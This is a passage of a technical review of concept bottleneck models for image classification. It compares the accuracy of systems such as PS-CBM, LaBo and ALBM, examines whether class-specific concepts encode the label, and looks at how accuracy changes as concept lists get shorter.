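PS-CBM leads LaBo by 5.5 points in the published averages, but the results for the individual datasets imply a lead of only 3.3 or 3.4 points. With the larger encoder, the lead is 1.8 points. The difference in concept counts comes largely from settings, since LaBo keeps 50 concepts per class even if fewer would be enough. The class-specific system of Srivastava and colleagues uses fewer than a tenth as many concepts as LaBo.

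The systems also differ in where their concepts come from. PS-CBM used concepts that GPT-4o wrote with images of each class as input. LaBo used its original GPT-3 concepts. Zhao and colleagues ran DN-CBM on dictionary words and Res-CBM on words from existing databases and image annotations. The other three systems in the table used GPT-3.5 without images.

PS-CBM also trains a concept layer with the help of a second CLIP encoder (ViT-B/16), while LaBo classifies from raw CLIP scores. With the small main encoder, PS-CBM beats the linear probe on all 11 datasets, which better concepts alone can't easily explain. If the concept layer is linear, as its description suggests, the complete model is a linear classifier on the same embeddings as the probe. The extra accuracy would then have to come from the training, perhaps including the second encoder's contribution. This would fit with PS-CBM's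 smaller lead over LaBo when the main encoder is larger than the second one.

When Zhao and colleagues lowered the score threshold from 0.20 to 0.15, the average number of concepts barely changed, from 545 to 548, but accuracy fell by 2.2 points, about two thirds of the recalculated lead over LaBo. The threshold also helps decide which images count as examples of a concept, so the drop probably comes from these training labels.

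Class-specific generation may produce more relevant concepts. Zhao and colleagues measured the average CLIP score between each class and its concepts on textures, satellite images and human actions. The score was 0.222 to 0.230 for LaBo and 0.199 to 0.225 for the shared list of Oikarinen and colleagues. PS-CBM scored higher than both, at 0.249 to 0.265, but its concepts came from a model given pictures of the classes.

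Even with relevant concepts, a prediction is hard to read if the weights are spread over too many of them. The conference version of *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down three bird predictions by concept. In LaBo, the five largest contributions make up only 1% to 2% of the total, and thousands of other concepts make up the rest. In PS-CBM and the class-specific system of Srivastava and colleagues, the top five make up nearly all of the total. Both systems have sparse final layers, so the difference comes more from the weights than from how classes share concepts.

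### Adding a class

Suppose someone adds a zebra to the six classes, with the concepts "four legs", "hooves" and "black and white stripes". In a shared pool, only the stripes are new. But every class may use the new concept, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that adding concepts to their model requires retraining both the concept layer and the final layer. In a partly shared pool, the zebra becomes the third class assigned to "four legs" and "hooves". The zebra photographs also change the score patterns that PS-CBM compares, so it has to merge concepts again before retraining.

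If a zebra class were added, LaBo would select a list of concepts for it, and its lists for the other classes could change too. Its discriminability score compares a concept's match with all the classes, so a concept that had singled out the horse could score lower if it matched the zebra equally well.

ALBM is the easiest to extend. The zebra needs one description per attribute, and the totals for the other classes stay the same. Zhang and colleagues don't even train weights for the new class. They average the weights of the existing classes, with more influence for those with similar names:

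*w*<sub>new</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> π<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>*, with π<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*n<sub>i</sub>* · *n*<sub>new</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*n<sub>j</sub>* · *n*<sub>new</sub>)

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the list of attribute weights for class *i*, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the text embedding of its name. If the embeddings have length 1, this formula gives similar classes only slightly more influence than dissimilar ones. Suppose the zebra's similarity is 0.90 to the horse, 0.85 to the deer, 0.75 to the bird, 0.70 to the car and the truck, and 0.65 to the airplane. The horse gets 19% of the influence and the airplane 15%. Longer embeddings or a scale factor in the exponent would give the horse a larger share.

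The borrowed weights raise ALBM's average accuracy on classes left out of training only slightly, from 55.2% with descriptions alone to 57.5% over nine datasets. The trained attribute embeddings raise it to 58.2%. On ImageNet, accuracy is almost the same for new classes (73.9%) as for trained ones (75.0%). On CUB, it is 91.9% for the trained species but only 27.8% for the new ones, while CLIP reaches 60.1% on the new species when it can use their names. ALBM would therefore often fail to recognise a bird species added without labelled photographs.

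## Whether class-specific concepts encode the label

Methods that tie concepts to particular classes risk label encoding, in which a concept's score detects one class regardless of the concept's text. Suppose the score for "black wingtips" is high for every white pelican, even when the wingtips are not visible, and low for herring gulls whose black wingtips are visible. The model may recognise pelicans perfectly, but "black wingtips" is a false explanation of how it does so. Zhao and colleagues list possible leakage among the drawbacks of fully class-specific pools, although the concept labels in their own partly shared model raise the same concern.

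The charge rests on four claims:

- A description can identify a class without using its name.
- A classifier that ties descriptions to classes can reduce to comparing each image with one summary text per class.
- CLIP can respond to the kind of object in the picture instead of the feature in the text.
- The labels that train a concept layer can contain the class.

Some claims apply only to certain models. For example, LaBo takes its scores directly from CLIP, so it has no concept layer to train on bad labels.

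### Descriptions that identify a class without naming it

LaBo's class-name filter acts on a concept only if the concept contains every word of a class name. The filter from Oikarinen and colleagues compares text embeddings, so it can also catch synonyms. Both filters can miss a phrase that identifies a class without resembling its name.

Yang and colleagues print LaBo's three highest-weighted concepts for some randomly chosen classes, and Zhang and colleagues do the same for others. Several of these concepts contain part of the class name or a fact that no photograph could show:

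| Class | Concept in LaBo | What identifies the class |
|---|---|---|
| Barberton daisy | "named after the city of barberton" | Half of the name |
| Tiger lily | "scientific name is lilium columbianum" | A Latin name |
| Arctic tern | "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia" | The breeding range |
| Baby back ribs | "black pepper on the ribs" | The last word of the name |

All four comply with LaBo's rules. The dataset misspells the daisy's name as "barbeton daisy", but the concept would also have passed with the correct spelling because it lacks the word "daisy".

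These phrases help the classifier only if CLIP associates them with the right pictures. CLIP learned from captions, and captions of the daisy may well include "Barberton", while few captions of a tern list the countries where it breeds. So the tern concept could be useless as a hidden label. It is a poor explanation either way, because nobody can check it against the photograph.

The daisy's top concept gives the flower's scientific name as "taraxacum officinal", which is the name of the common dandelion with a letter missing. The dandelion is another class in Flower-102. GPT-3 probably wrote the sentence about the dandelion, LaBo replaced "dandelion" with "flower", and the linear layer then gave the concept a large weight for the daisy.

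Yang and colleagues also tested how much the names themselves are worth. With 16 training images per class and a smaller CLIP encoder, they compared LaBo with a version that kept the class names in the concepts:

| Dataset | Names removed | Names kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 37.29% | 37.53% | 0.24 |
| Food-101 | 76.04% | 77.83% | 1.79 |
| Flower-102 | 92.37% | 93.18% | 0.81 |
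| DTD | 64.78% | 65.37% | 0.59 |
| UCF-101 | 80.07% | 80.10% | 0.03 |

The small gains could mean that class names matter little once the model has 16 labelled images per class. They could also mean that the other concepts already provide the information the name would add. Since a long list of random words can match a linear probe, accuracy after training is a weak test of what any text contributes.

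In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-3's concepts for ImageNet with phrases from Wikipedia and from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. On a two-dimensional map, the embeddings of these human-written phrases overlapped more with those of the class names than the embeddings of GPT-3's concepts did. They think this is why the human-written text was slightly more accurate in most settings. WordNet phrases were 1.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3's concepts with eight images per class, 1.7 points less accurate with one image, and equally accurate with all the data.

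### From class descriptions to zero-shot classification

A clearer test of the text leaves out training altogether. Suppose class *y* has *k* concepts, *C<sub>y</sub>*, and gives each of them a weight of 1/*k* and every other concept a weight of zero. For an image embedding *x* and text embeddings *t<sub>c</sub>*, the total for the class is

(1/*k*) Σ<sub>*c* ∈ *C<sub>y</sub>*</sub> *x* · *t<sub>c</sub>* = *x* · [ (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*c* ∈ *C<sub>y</sub>*</sub> *t<sub>c</sub>* ].

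The right-hand side is the image's similarity to a single vector, the mean of the class's text embeddings. If two concepts have embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), an image with embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and 0.80 on them, for an average of 0.88. The mean of the two concept embeddings is (0.8, 0.4), and its dot product with the image embedding is also 0.88.

This is zero-shot classification by description, which Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick proposed in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022). It needs no training images. Ordinary zero-shot classification with CLIP compares an image with the class names, as in "a photo of a white pelican". Menon and Vondrick average the image's similarity to several descriptions of each class, and their descriptions include the class name.

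The reduction matters because an average can be accurate even if none of its parts measures what its text describes. Each text embedding is the class mean plus a remainder, *t<sub>c</sub>* = *m<sub>y</sub>* + *d<sub>c</sub>*. The remainders distinguish "black wingtips" from "long yellow bill" within the pelican's list, but they sum to zero across the list. With equal weights, they therefore cancel, and the pelican's total depends only on the part its descriptions share.

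The reduction does not show that the individual scores are wrong, though. If CLIP detected wingtips and bills reliably, the average would be a sensible summary of the evidence. Trained weights also change the sum. In ALBM, where each class can use only its own descriptions, Zhang and colleagues raised average accuracy on the trained classes from 54.2% with equal weights to 74.0% with learned ones. Some of this gain may come from giving more weight to informative features, and some may come from merely rescaling classes whose texts score too high or too low on every image.

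LaBo starts from the same classifier, because its initial weights favour each class's own concepts. Let a class's own concepts have weight *a* after the softmax and all others weight *b*, with *a* > *b*, and let *s<sub>c</sub>* be the image's score on concept *c*. The total for class *y* is

*a* Σ<sub>*c* in *C<sub>y</sub>*</sub> *s<sub>c</sub>* + *b* Σ<sub>*c* not in *C<sub>y</sub>*</sub> *s<sub>c</sub>* = (*a* − *b*) Σ<sub>*c* in *C<sub>y</sub>*</sub> *s<sub>c</sub>* + *b* Σ<sub>all *c*</sub> *s<sub>c</sub>*.

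The last term is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class is predicted. If the lists are equally long and have no concepts in common, untrained LaBo makes exactly the same predictions as zero-shot classification by description. The result is the same whether the softmax runs over the concepts, as Yang and colleagues say, or sums over the classes, as in their printed formula.

This probably helps explain LaBo's lead with one training image per class, where it averages 63.35% and the linear probe 51.69%. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy before training. But Zhang and colleagues measured the zero-shot accuracy of LaBo's concepts, so the table below compares that figure with LaBo's lead on each dataset. The first two columns come from Zhang and colleagues and the rest from Yang and colleagues, all with the larger CLIP encoder.

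| Dataset | Zero-shot, class names | Zero-shot, LaBo's concepts | Probe, one image | LaBo, one image | LaBo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 64.0% | 62.4% | 91.1% | 28.6 |
| Food-101 | 91.0% | 52.2% | 57.8% | 80.4% | 22.7 |
| DTD | 53.2% | 37.9% | 41.7% | 53.6% | 11.9 |
| ImageNet | 71.4% | 37.8% | 42.3% | 51.1% | 8.8 |
| Flower-102 | 79.3% | 34.2% | 88.1% | 82.1% | −6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.6% | 31.1% | 39.3% | 62.7% | 23.5 |
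| CUB | 63.4% | 16.2% | 47.7% | 54.2% | 6.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 32.6% | 15.7% | 28.3% | 32.7% | 4.5 |

LaBo's lead tends to be larger on datasets where its descriptions work better without training, but the pattern is loose. LaBo has a large lead on CIFAR-100 despite modest zero-shot accuracy. It has no lead on Flower-102, perhaps because the probe already does so well there with one image.

The starting weights are not enough on their own. When Yang and colleagues removed the softmax, one-image accuracy fell to 52.66%, only about a point above the probe. The softmax may help by keeping the trained weights close to where they started.

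The table is also evidence against the claim that LaBo's descriptions simply encode the class names. If they did, they should work nearly as well as the names, but on CUB they reach 16.2% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the names. Menon and Vondrick's descriptions reach only 3.9% after Zhang and colleagues remove the class names from them. Both results are well above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so the descriptions carry some information about the species, but far less than the names do. The descriptions come closest to the names on CIFAR-10 and DTD, with roughly 70% to 75% of their accuracy. CIFAR-10 has only ten everyday classes, so an ordinary visual description such as "soft muzzle" is often enough to identify the class.

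Even an explicit class name helps only if CLIP associates it with the right images. ALBM's description of the Boeing 707-320 contains the label itself, in the phrase "the 707-320B and 707-320C". Yet ALBM's descriptions reach only 18.0% zero-shot accuracy on FGVC-Aircraft.

### What CLIP scores when the feature is missing

The claim about CLIP concerns individual scores. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether a concept's score depends on its presence in the image. They chose pairs of classes and a concept that belongs only to the first class, then compared CLIP's average score for the concept on images of the first class with the concept, images of the first class without it, and images of the second class. They sampled the images ten times for each combination.

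The test covered CUB, ImageNet and MonumAI, a collection of monuments in different architectural styles. The concepts were mostly parts, such as tails, paws and arches. The scores in the table are evidently cosines multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | First class, concept present | First class, concept absent | Second class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
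| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept score higher than those with it. A rate of 0.50 is chance level. On CUB, removing the concept while keeping the class raises the average score by 0.03, though it should lower it. Changing the class while the concept stays absent lowers the average by 2.88. On ImageNet, the two differences are 0.17 and 4.36.

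The CUB result may exaggerate the problem. A single crowd worker annotated each photograph, and such workers sometimes mark parts that aren't visible, so some images may be in the wrong group. Such errors would bring the first two averages closer together. They are less likely to explain the ImageNet result, for which Kazmierczak and colleagues used a dataset with detailed annotations of object parts. The short concepts are another limitation. Even if CLIP's scores don't depend on whether a tail is in the frame, they may still differ between a red tail and a brown one, and most bird descriptions are about differences of that kind.

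The test also cannot show that a score separates one class from all the others, including closely related ones, as label encoding requires. A score for "beak" may be high for any bird, whether or not its beak is visible, and low for cars. Such a score would be an unreliable beak detector, but it would be of little use for identifying which of 200 species is in the picture.

Other measurements point to weak grounding. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports class accuracy and concept accuracy for bottlenecks built on CLIP scores. RIVAL and AwA2 are image collections with annotated attributes.

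| Dataset | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 75.84% | 24.43% |
| AwA2 | 90.14% | 49.02% |
| RIVAL | 95.63% | 58.85% |

The classifier is right far more often than its concepts on all three datasets, and the gap is widest for CUB, the dataset with the finest distinctions. Label encoding would produce this pattern. Noisy concept scores would too if the linear layer had learned to combine many of them, so the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause.

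*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Jeon and colleagues deleted the image region a concept refers to, the concept scores of label-free bottlenecks kept 87% to 90% of their value. Such a percentage is hard to interpret when scores have a high baseline, as raw CLIP scores do. In the pelican example at the start, "long yellow bill" scored 0.27 and a missing feature scored 0.18. A drop from 0.27 to 0.24 would keep 89% of the value but would be a third of the way to 0.18.

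### Concept labels that contain the class

Many newer models train a concept layer instead of using CLIP's scores directly, so they need labels that state which images show which concepts. In PS-CBM, Zhao and colleagues compute these labels automatically. The label for image *i* and concept *j* is

The value for image *i* and concept *j* is 1 if the image's class is among the classes assigned to the concept and CLIP's score for the pair is above 0.20, and 0 otherwise.

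An exclusive concept can have a positive label only on images of its one class. The CLIP threshold can turn some of these labels negative, but probably not many, because PS-CBM's concepts averaged about 0.25 or more on their own classes in the three datasets Zhao and colleagues checked. The labels for an exclusive concept are then nearly the same as the labels for its class.

This does the most harm when the language model's answers are incomplete. Suppose GPT-4o lists "black wingtips" for white pelicans but omits it for herring gulls, which also have them. Every gull photograph then counts as an example of a bird without black wingtips, even when they are clearly visible. To fit these labels, the concept layer has to respond to black wingtips on pelicans but not on gulls, and the easiest way to do that is to detect pelicans.

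Srivastava and colleagues use an object detector, Grounding-DINO, but for each training image they give it only the concepts that a language model wrote for that image's class. They never test for a concept on images of other classes, so the gull example has the same problem here. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the same procedure with OWLv2 as the detector.

The detector can still label images of the same class differently. If it works well, it finds no wingtips on a pelican whose wings are out of frame, and the label is negative. Training then pushes the concept layer to use the wingtips as well as the species. PS-CBM applies a threshold to CLIP's scores for the same purpose, but the presence test suggests that CLIP is bad at detecting whether a concept is visible.

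#### The first exclusive concept

Zhao and colleagues varied *K*, the maximum number of exclusive concepts per class. Accuracy rose sharply from *K* = 0 to *K* = 1 and was stable beyond *K* = 2. Their combined measure of accuracy and list length was highest at *K* = 1.

Label encoding would produce this pattern. A model without exclusive concepts has to identify each class from a combination of shared features. Adding one exclusive concept per class lets the model learn a separate detector for each class, and a second detector for the same class would add little.

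But concepts that don't encode the label could produce the same pattern. If each class has one distinguishing mark, the first exclusive concept should help most. Raising *K* from 0 to 1 also adds up to one concept per class, or up to 200 on CUB. A fairer comparison would add the same number of shared concepts instead.

Exclusive concepts are not always necessary either. With the larger encoder, Zhao and colleagues chose *K* = 0 for Flower-102, and the model reached 99.5%, against 99.4% for the linear probe. They chose a *K* between 1 and 5 for the other 21 combinations of dataset and encoder. Flower-102 is unusually easy for the larger encoder, so this result does not show that the other combinations could do without exclusive concepts.

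#### A comparison of labels by class and by image

Saralajew and colleagues tested the effect of class-based labels more directly. They trained models on CUB's human annotations, without CLIP, using the same 112 concepts with two kinds of label. By-image labels record what the annotator saw in each photograph. By-class labels come from a majority vote over all photographs of a species, so every image of that species gets the same labels.

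With by-class labels, a model can predict every concept perfectly without detecting any of them, by recognising the species and looking up its list of concepts. The two kinds of label agree for about 82% of image–concept pairs, so a model that reported exactly what each image shows would score about 82% on the by-class labels. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 94.8%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy this far above 82% requires cues to the species.

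They then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores. In the table, the "local" model computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so no score can depend on the whole bird.

| Model | Concept labels | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | By class | 69.0% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | By image | 57.2% |
| Local model | By class | 42.8% |
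| Local model | By image | 25.2% |

By-class labels raise species accuracy by 12 points in the ordinary bottleneck and by 18 in the local model. By-image labels are noisier, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The best classifier that used the by-image annotations themselves reached 37.5%. Even with by-image labels, therefore, the ordinary bottleneck's scores carry much more information about the species than the annotations do.

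The local model also shows where each concept score comes from. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring patch was close to the body part the concept describes. It was close for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts with by-class labels, and for 59% and 46% with by-image labels. The head is the easiest part to identify a species by, so the model trained on by-class labels often used it to predict the colour of the wings or the belly.

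The labels in PS-CBM and in the work of Srivastava and colleagues fall between these two kinds, because they depend on both the class and a score or detection for each image. The CUB comparison therefore shows the direction of the effect, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for these labels.

### When a class detector is not a leak

A high correlation between a concept and one class does not prove that the concept leaks the label, because some features occur in only one class. PS-CBM's model of CIFAR-10 correctly assigns "horizontal stabilizers" only to the airplane class and "a beak" only to the bird class. A perfect beak detector and a perfect bird detector would give the same output for nearly every picture in that dataset. Biologists and doctors look for diagnostic features for this reason.

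A formal definition has to allow for such features. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage with mutual information. Let *C* be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* the model's version of it, and *Y* the class. The concept leaks if

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*),

which means that the model's version reveals more about the class than the concept itself does.

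Suppose there are 200 equally common species, and only the pelican has a throat pouch. If the pouch is visible in every pelican photograph, the concept's true value carries 0.045 bits of information about the species. A pelican detector's output carries the same amount, so it doesn't count as a leak. If the pouch is visible in only 60% of pelican photographs, the true value carries 0.025 bits, but the output of a detector that responds to every pelican still carries 0.045, so it leaks 0.020 bits.

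The result therefore depends on what "true value" means. If concepts are labeled by class, every pelican is marked as having a pouch and the surplus is zero. Labeling by image makes the surplus positive, even though the model's scores are the same. We can use a leakage figure to judge explanations only if the annotations record what is visible in each image.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies this kind of measure to several types of concept model, using automatically found concepts. Concept-task leakage is the average surplus information that concept predictions carry about the class, and inter-concept leakage is the average surplus that two concept predictions carry about each other. A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a vector as well as a score. ProbCBM and ECBM are two other variants of the concept bottleneck.

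| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little. Low leakage also doesn't mean that a model's concepts explain its predictions. ECBM's leakage is close to zero because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

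Debole and colleagues studied models closer to the ones discussed here, and their leakage test compares a model's scores with human annotations of the same concepts. But neither their work nor these figures separate exclusive concepts from shared ones, which testing the criticism of class-specific pools requires.

Saralajew and colleagues cite Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that an accurate model may need some leakage when the concept list is incomplete. CUB's annotations are incomplete in this sense, since they support only about 37% accuracy by themselves. Leakage can therefore be justified on grounds of accuracy, but it still makes the explanation misleading. If the score for "black wingtips" includes other evidence for pelicans, it will mislead a reader about the wingtips. Corrections also become unreliable, because the classifier uses the score as evidence about the species, while a person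 who changes it is thinking only of the wings.

### Tests that tell a feature from a class

Two detectors that agree on ordinary photographs can still disagree on unusual ones. For "black wingtips", four kinds of photograph are enough to separate them:

| Photograph | Score of a wingtip detector | Score of a pelican detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pelican, wingtips visible | High | High |
| Pelican, wingtips hidden | Low | High |
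| Gull, black wingtips visible | High | Low |
| Gull, wingtips hidden | Low | Low |

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested three of these four combinations but left out the most useful one for detecting label encoding, the other class with the feature present. A score that is high only for pelicans encodes the label, while one that is high for both pelicans and gulls, whether or not their wingtips are visible, responds to a broad category such as seabirds. In PS-CBM, this test would use photographs of a class that has the feature but is missing from the concept's list of classes.

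If the feature is unique to one class, no natural photograph can fill the third row, but an edited one could, such as a photograph of a gull with a throat pouch added. Stammer and colleagues edit images in a similar way to find out what their automatically discovered patterns respond to.

#### Blurring the feature

Editing also helps with the second row, because photographs with hidden wingtips tend to differ in pose and distance as well. Using models trained on by-class labels, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. They also blurred random areas and unrelated parts, since any damage to an image may lower its scores.

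| Model | Drop when the right part is blurred | Extra drop compared with a random area | Extra drop compared with an unrelated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 |
| CEM (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 |

Blurring hardly changed the CEM's concept scores, although it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. In the local model, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. This fits the earlier finding that the model often uses the head to predict concepts about the rest of the body. The local model seems to pass the test when the results are averaged, so a blur test needs separate results for each part.

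#### Swapping descriptions between classes

Another test is to swap the pelican's descriptions with the cardinal's and see whether the model's predictions follow the text. In zero-shot classification by description, the swap gives the pelican's total score to the cardinal, so the model necessarily labels pelicans as cardinals.

The effect of swapping concepts between classes and then retraining depends on the model's design. In LaBo, every class can use every concept, so a swap changes only the starting weights. With enough training images, the linear layer can recover regardless of what the descriptions mean, so the test would be informative only with very few images. In ALBM, each class must use its own list, so a swap followed by retraining should lower accuracy if the text matters. A long enough list would weaken the test even in ALBM, for the same reason that Tapli and colleagues could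 build accurate linear bottlenecks from random strings.

The swap is most informative for models with class-based concept labels. In PS-CBM, it would assign "black wingtips" to the cardinal before the labels are computed. Cardinals would become the only positive examples of black wingtips, and the concept layer would learn to detect cardinals under that name. If accuracy stayed the same, it would be coming from the class labels rather than the meaning of the concept text. CLIP's threshold of 0.20 might prevent this by rejecting "black wingtips" for nearly every cardinal. It might also let many through, since CLIP scores are often close to 0.20 even when a feature is missing, as with the score of 0.18 for "bright red head" on the pelican. The share of swapped labels that pass the threshold would be worth measuring, because it shows how much the labels depend on the image once the class is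 fixed.

Srivastava and colleagues use Grounding-DINO as their detector. If it rarely finds black wingtips on a cardinal, a swap should leave few positive labels and accuracy should fall, which would be evidence that their labels depend on what is in the picture. A model could still pass the swap test and fail on the gull, because the detector would reject wingtips on cardinals but would never have been run to detect them on gulls.

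## Accuracy as the concept budget shrinks

With hundreds of concepts, a linear layer can nearly match the accuracy of a linear probe whatever the concepts mean, so accuracy is better evidence about the choice of concepts when the list is short. The published results for short lists come from different encoders and models, and some give the number of concepts per class while others give the total for the whole model.

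### From 50 concepts per class to one

Yang and colleagues ran LaBo's full selection objective at five budgets with the larger CLIP encoder (ViT-L/14). The table shows average accuracy over their 11 datasets for different numbers of training images per class. The last column gives the number of datasets on which the whole bottleneck can have more than 768 concepts, the dimension of the embedding.

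| Concepts per class | 1 image | 2 images | 4 images | 8 images | 16 images | All images | Datasets above 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.89% | 52.45% | 61.76% | 65.99% | 69.61% | 78.95% | 1 |
| 5 | 52.54% | 61.13% | 67.22% | 72.90% | 75.62% | 83.83% | 2 |
| 10 | 58.00% | 64.59% | 69.90% | 74.50% | 77.43% | 84.66% | 7 |
| 25 | 61.72% | 66.33% | 71.39% | 75.28% | 79.04% | 85.26% | 9 |
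| 50 | 63.03% | 67.79% | 71.88% | 76.08% | 79.10% | 85.71% | 9 |

With all the training images, reducing the concepts per class from 50 to 5 lowers accuracy by 1.88 percentage points, and going from 5 to 1 lowers it by another 4.88. With one training image per class, the same two reductions lower accuracy by 10.49 and 10.65 points.

The steeper curve probably comes from LaBo's starting weights, which favour each class's own descriptions and which a single image can't change much. Each class's score is then close to an average over its own descriptions. If a class has 50 descriptions, a few that are wrong or describe something not visible in the image have little effect, but a class with one description depends on it entirely. With plenty of labelled images, the linear layer can learn to use other classes' concepts too, so a poor description of one class matters less.

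LaBo also loses its advantage over the linear probe as the list gets shorter. With one image per class, the probe averages 51.69%, and LaBo needs about five concepts per class to match it. With two images, the probe reaches 65.13%, and LaBo needs between 10 and 25 concepts per class. With four or more images, the probe beats LaBo at every budget in the table.

One concept per class means 7 concepts for HAM10000, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, so the average in the first row combines results from lists of very different lengths.

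### From 512 concepts to eight on CUB

Yan and colleagues count concepts across the whole model, so their curve covers much shorter lists. They used a smaller CLIP encoder (ViT-B/32) and all the training images. The table compares their learned lists for CUB with lists of the dataset's human-written attributes. CLIP scored these attributes for the third column, and annotators marked them on each photograph, with their confidence, for the last.

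| Concepts | Learned list | Human-written, scored by CLIP | Human-written, marked by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.67% | 12.64% | 3.75% |
| 16 | 48.55% | 26.41% | 7.15% |
| 32 | 60.27% | 28.69% | 9.78% |
| 64 | 64.25% | – | – |
| 200 | 63.88% | – | – |
| 312 | 65.17% | 52.60% | 43.37% |
| 400 | 64.05% | – | – |
| 512 | 67.64% | – | – |

Between 64 and 400 concepts, the learned list's accuracy stays within a 1.3-point range and doesn't rise steadily as concepts are added. Halving the list from 64 concepts lowers accuracy by 4.0 points, the next halving by 11.7, and the one after that by 16.9.

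The human-written attributes do far worse at equal budgets, but the comparison is unfair to them. For the lists shorter than 312, Yan and colleagues kept the attributes with the highest total confidence over all the photographs. This favours attributes that annotators often mark with confidence, but an attribute that most birds share does little to separate species. The learned lists come from a search that uses the class labels. Selection by confidence does not affect the 312-attribute row, which uses every human-written attribute. There the learned list leads the CLIP-scored attributes by 12.6 points, compared with 31.6 points at 32 concepts.

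### Ranked and random vocabularies

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares ranked concept lists with random ones at several lengths. Its model, MM-CBM, replaces the usual weights between concepts and classes with a second concept layer. One layer turns the image embedding into concept activations, and the other does the same for the text of a class name. The model sets negative activations to zero, multiplies the two activation vectors entry by entry and adds up the five largest products. It divides this sum by the norms of both vectors and predicts the class with the highest result.

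The importance of concept *c* is its average positive activation over the *N* class names:

*s<sub>c</sub>* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max(0, *a<sub>c</sub>*(*y*)),

where *a<sub>c</sub>*(*y*) is the activation for the name of class *y*. The ranking comes from a trained model with the full vocabulary, so it saves nothing on the first round of training. It also has no penalty for repetition.

The experiments use ViT-L/14 and all the training images. For "ranked" and "random", the researchers trained a new model on the shorter list. For "pruned", they deleted the lowest-ranked concepts from the finished model and left the rest unchanged.

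| Dataset | Concepts | Ranked | Random | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 50 | 38.62% | 10.92% | 10.10% |
| CUB | 100 | 48.08% | 24.25% | 18.76% |
| CUB | 200 | 60.16% | 65.54% | 48.62% |
| CUB | 300 | 70.74% | 72.44% | 68.43% |
| CUB | 370 (all) | 76.46% | – | 76.46% |
| ImageNet | 500 | 69.33% | 64.69% | 63.93% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.54% | 74.61% | 76.56% |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 80.38% | 80.01% | 81.75% |
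| ImageNet | 3,000 | 80.89% | 81.51% | 81.76% |
| ImageNet | 4,751 (all) | 81.74% | – | 81.74% |

On CUB, ranking beats random choice by 27.70 points at 50 concepts and by 23.83 at 100, but ranking is 5.38 points behind at 200. On ImageNet, ranking's lead shrinks from 4.64 points at 500 concepts to 0.37 at 2,000, and random choice is slightly ahead at 3,000. Each result is a single accuracy with no spread over several random draws, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

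The reversal on CUB suggests that the ranking places specialised concepts too low. Dropping the 70 lowest-ranked concepts from the full list lowers accuracy by 5.72 points, while dropping 70 at random lowers it by 4.02. A concept that matters for only two or three species has a low average over 200 class names, but classifying those species may depend on it.

The paper attributes the pattern to coverage, which here means the share of images with at least one positive label among the selected concepts. (LaBo's coverage term compares texts instead.) At 50 concepts, the ranked list covers 44.80% of the CUB images and the random list 22.59%. At 200, the random list covers slightly more, 85.41% against 82.90%. The list with higher coverage also has higher accuracy at every size, but a larger lead in coverage doesn't always come with a larger lead in accuracy. At 200 concepts, a 2.5-point lead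 in coverage comes with a 5.4-point lead in accuracy, while at 300, a 5.5-point lead in coverage comes with a lead of only 1.7 points in accuracy.

Low coverage is especially harmful in MM-CBM. When no listed concept applies to an image, training pushes down all of that image's activations, leaving the model little positive evidence for any class. A linear layer on raw CLIP scores avoids this problem because every concept gives every image a usable number. Yan and colleagues' random draws of 32 concepts reached 40.58% on CUB with a smaller encoder, nearly four times the accuracy of 50 random concepts here. The 27.70-point lead therefore reflects both this model's dependence on positive evidence and the quality of the ranking.

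#### Pruning without retraining

Pruning the CUB model to 50 concepts reduces its accuracy to 10.10%, but a model retrained on the same 50 concepts reaches 38.62%. The pruned model's remaining activations were trained together with the 320 that were removed.

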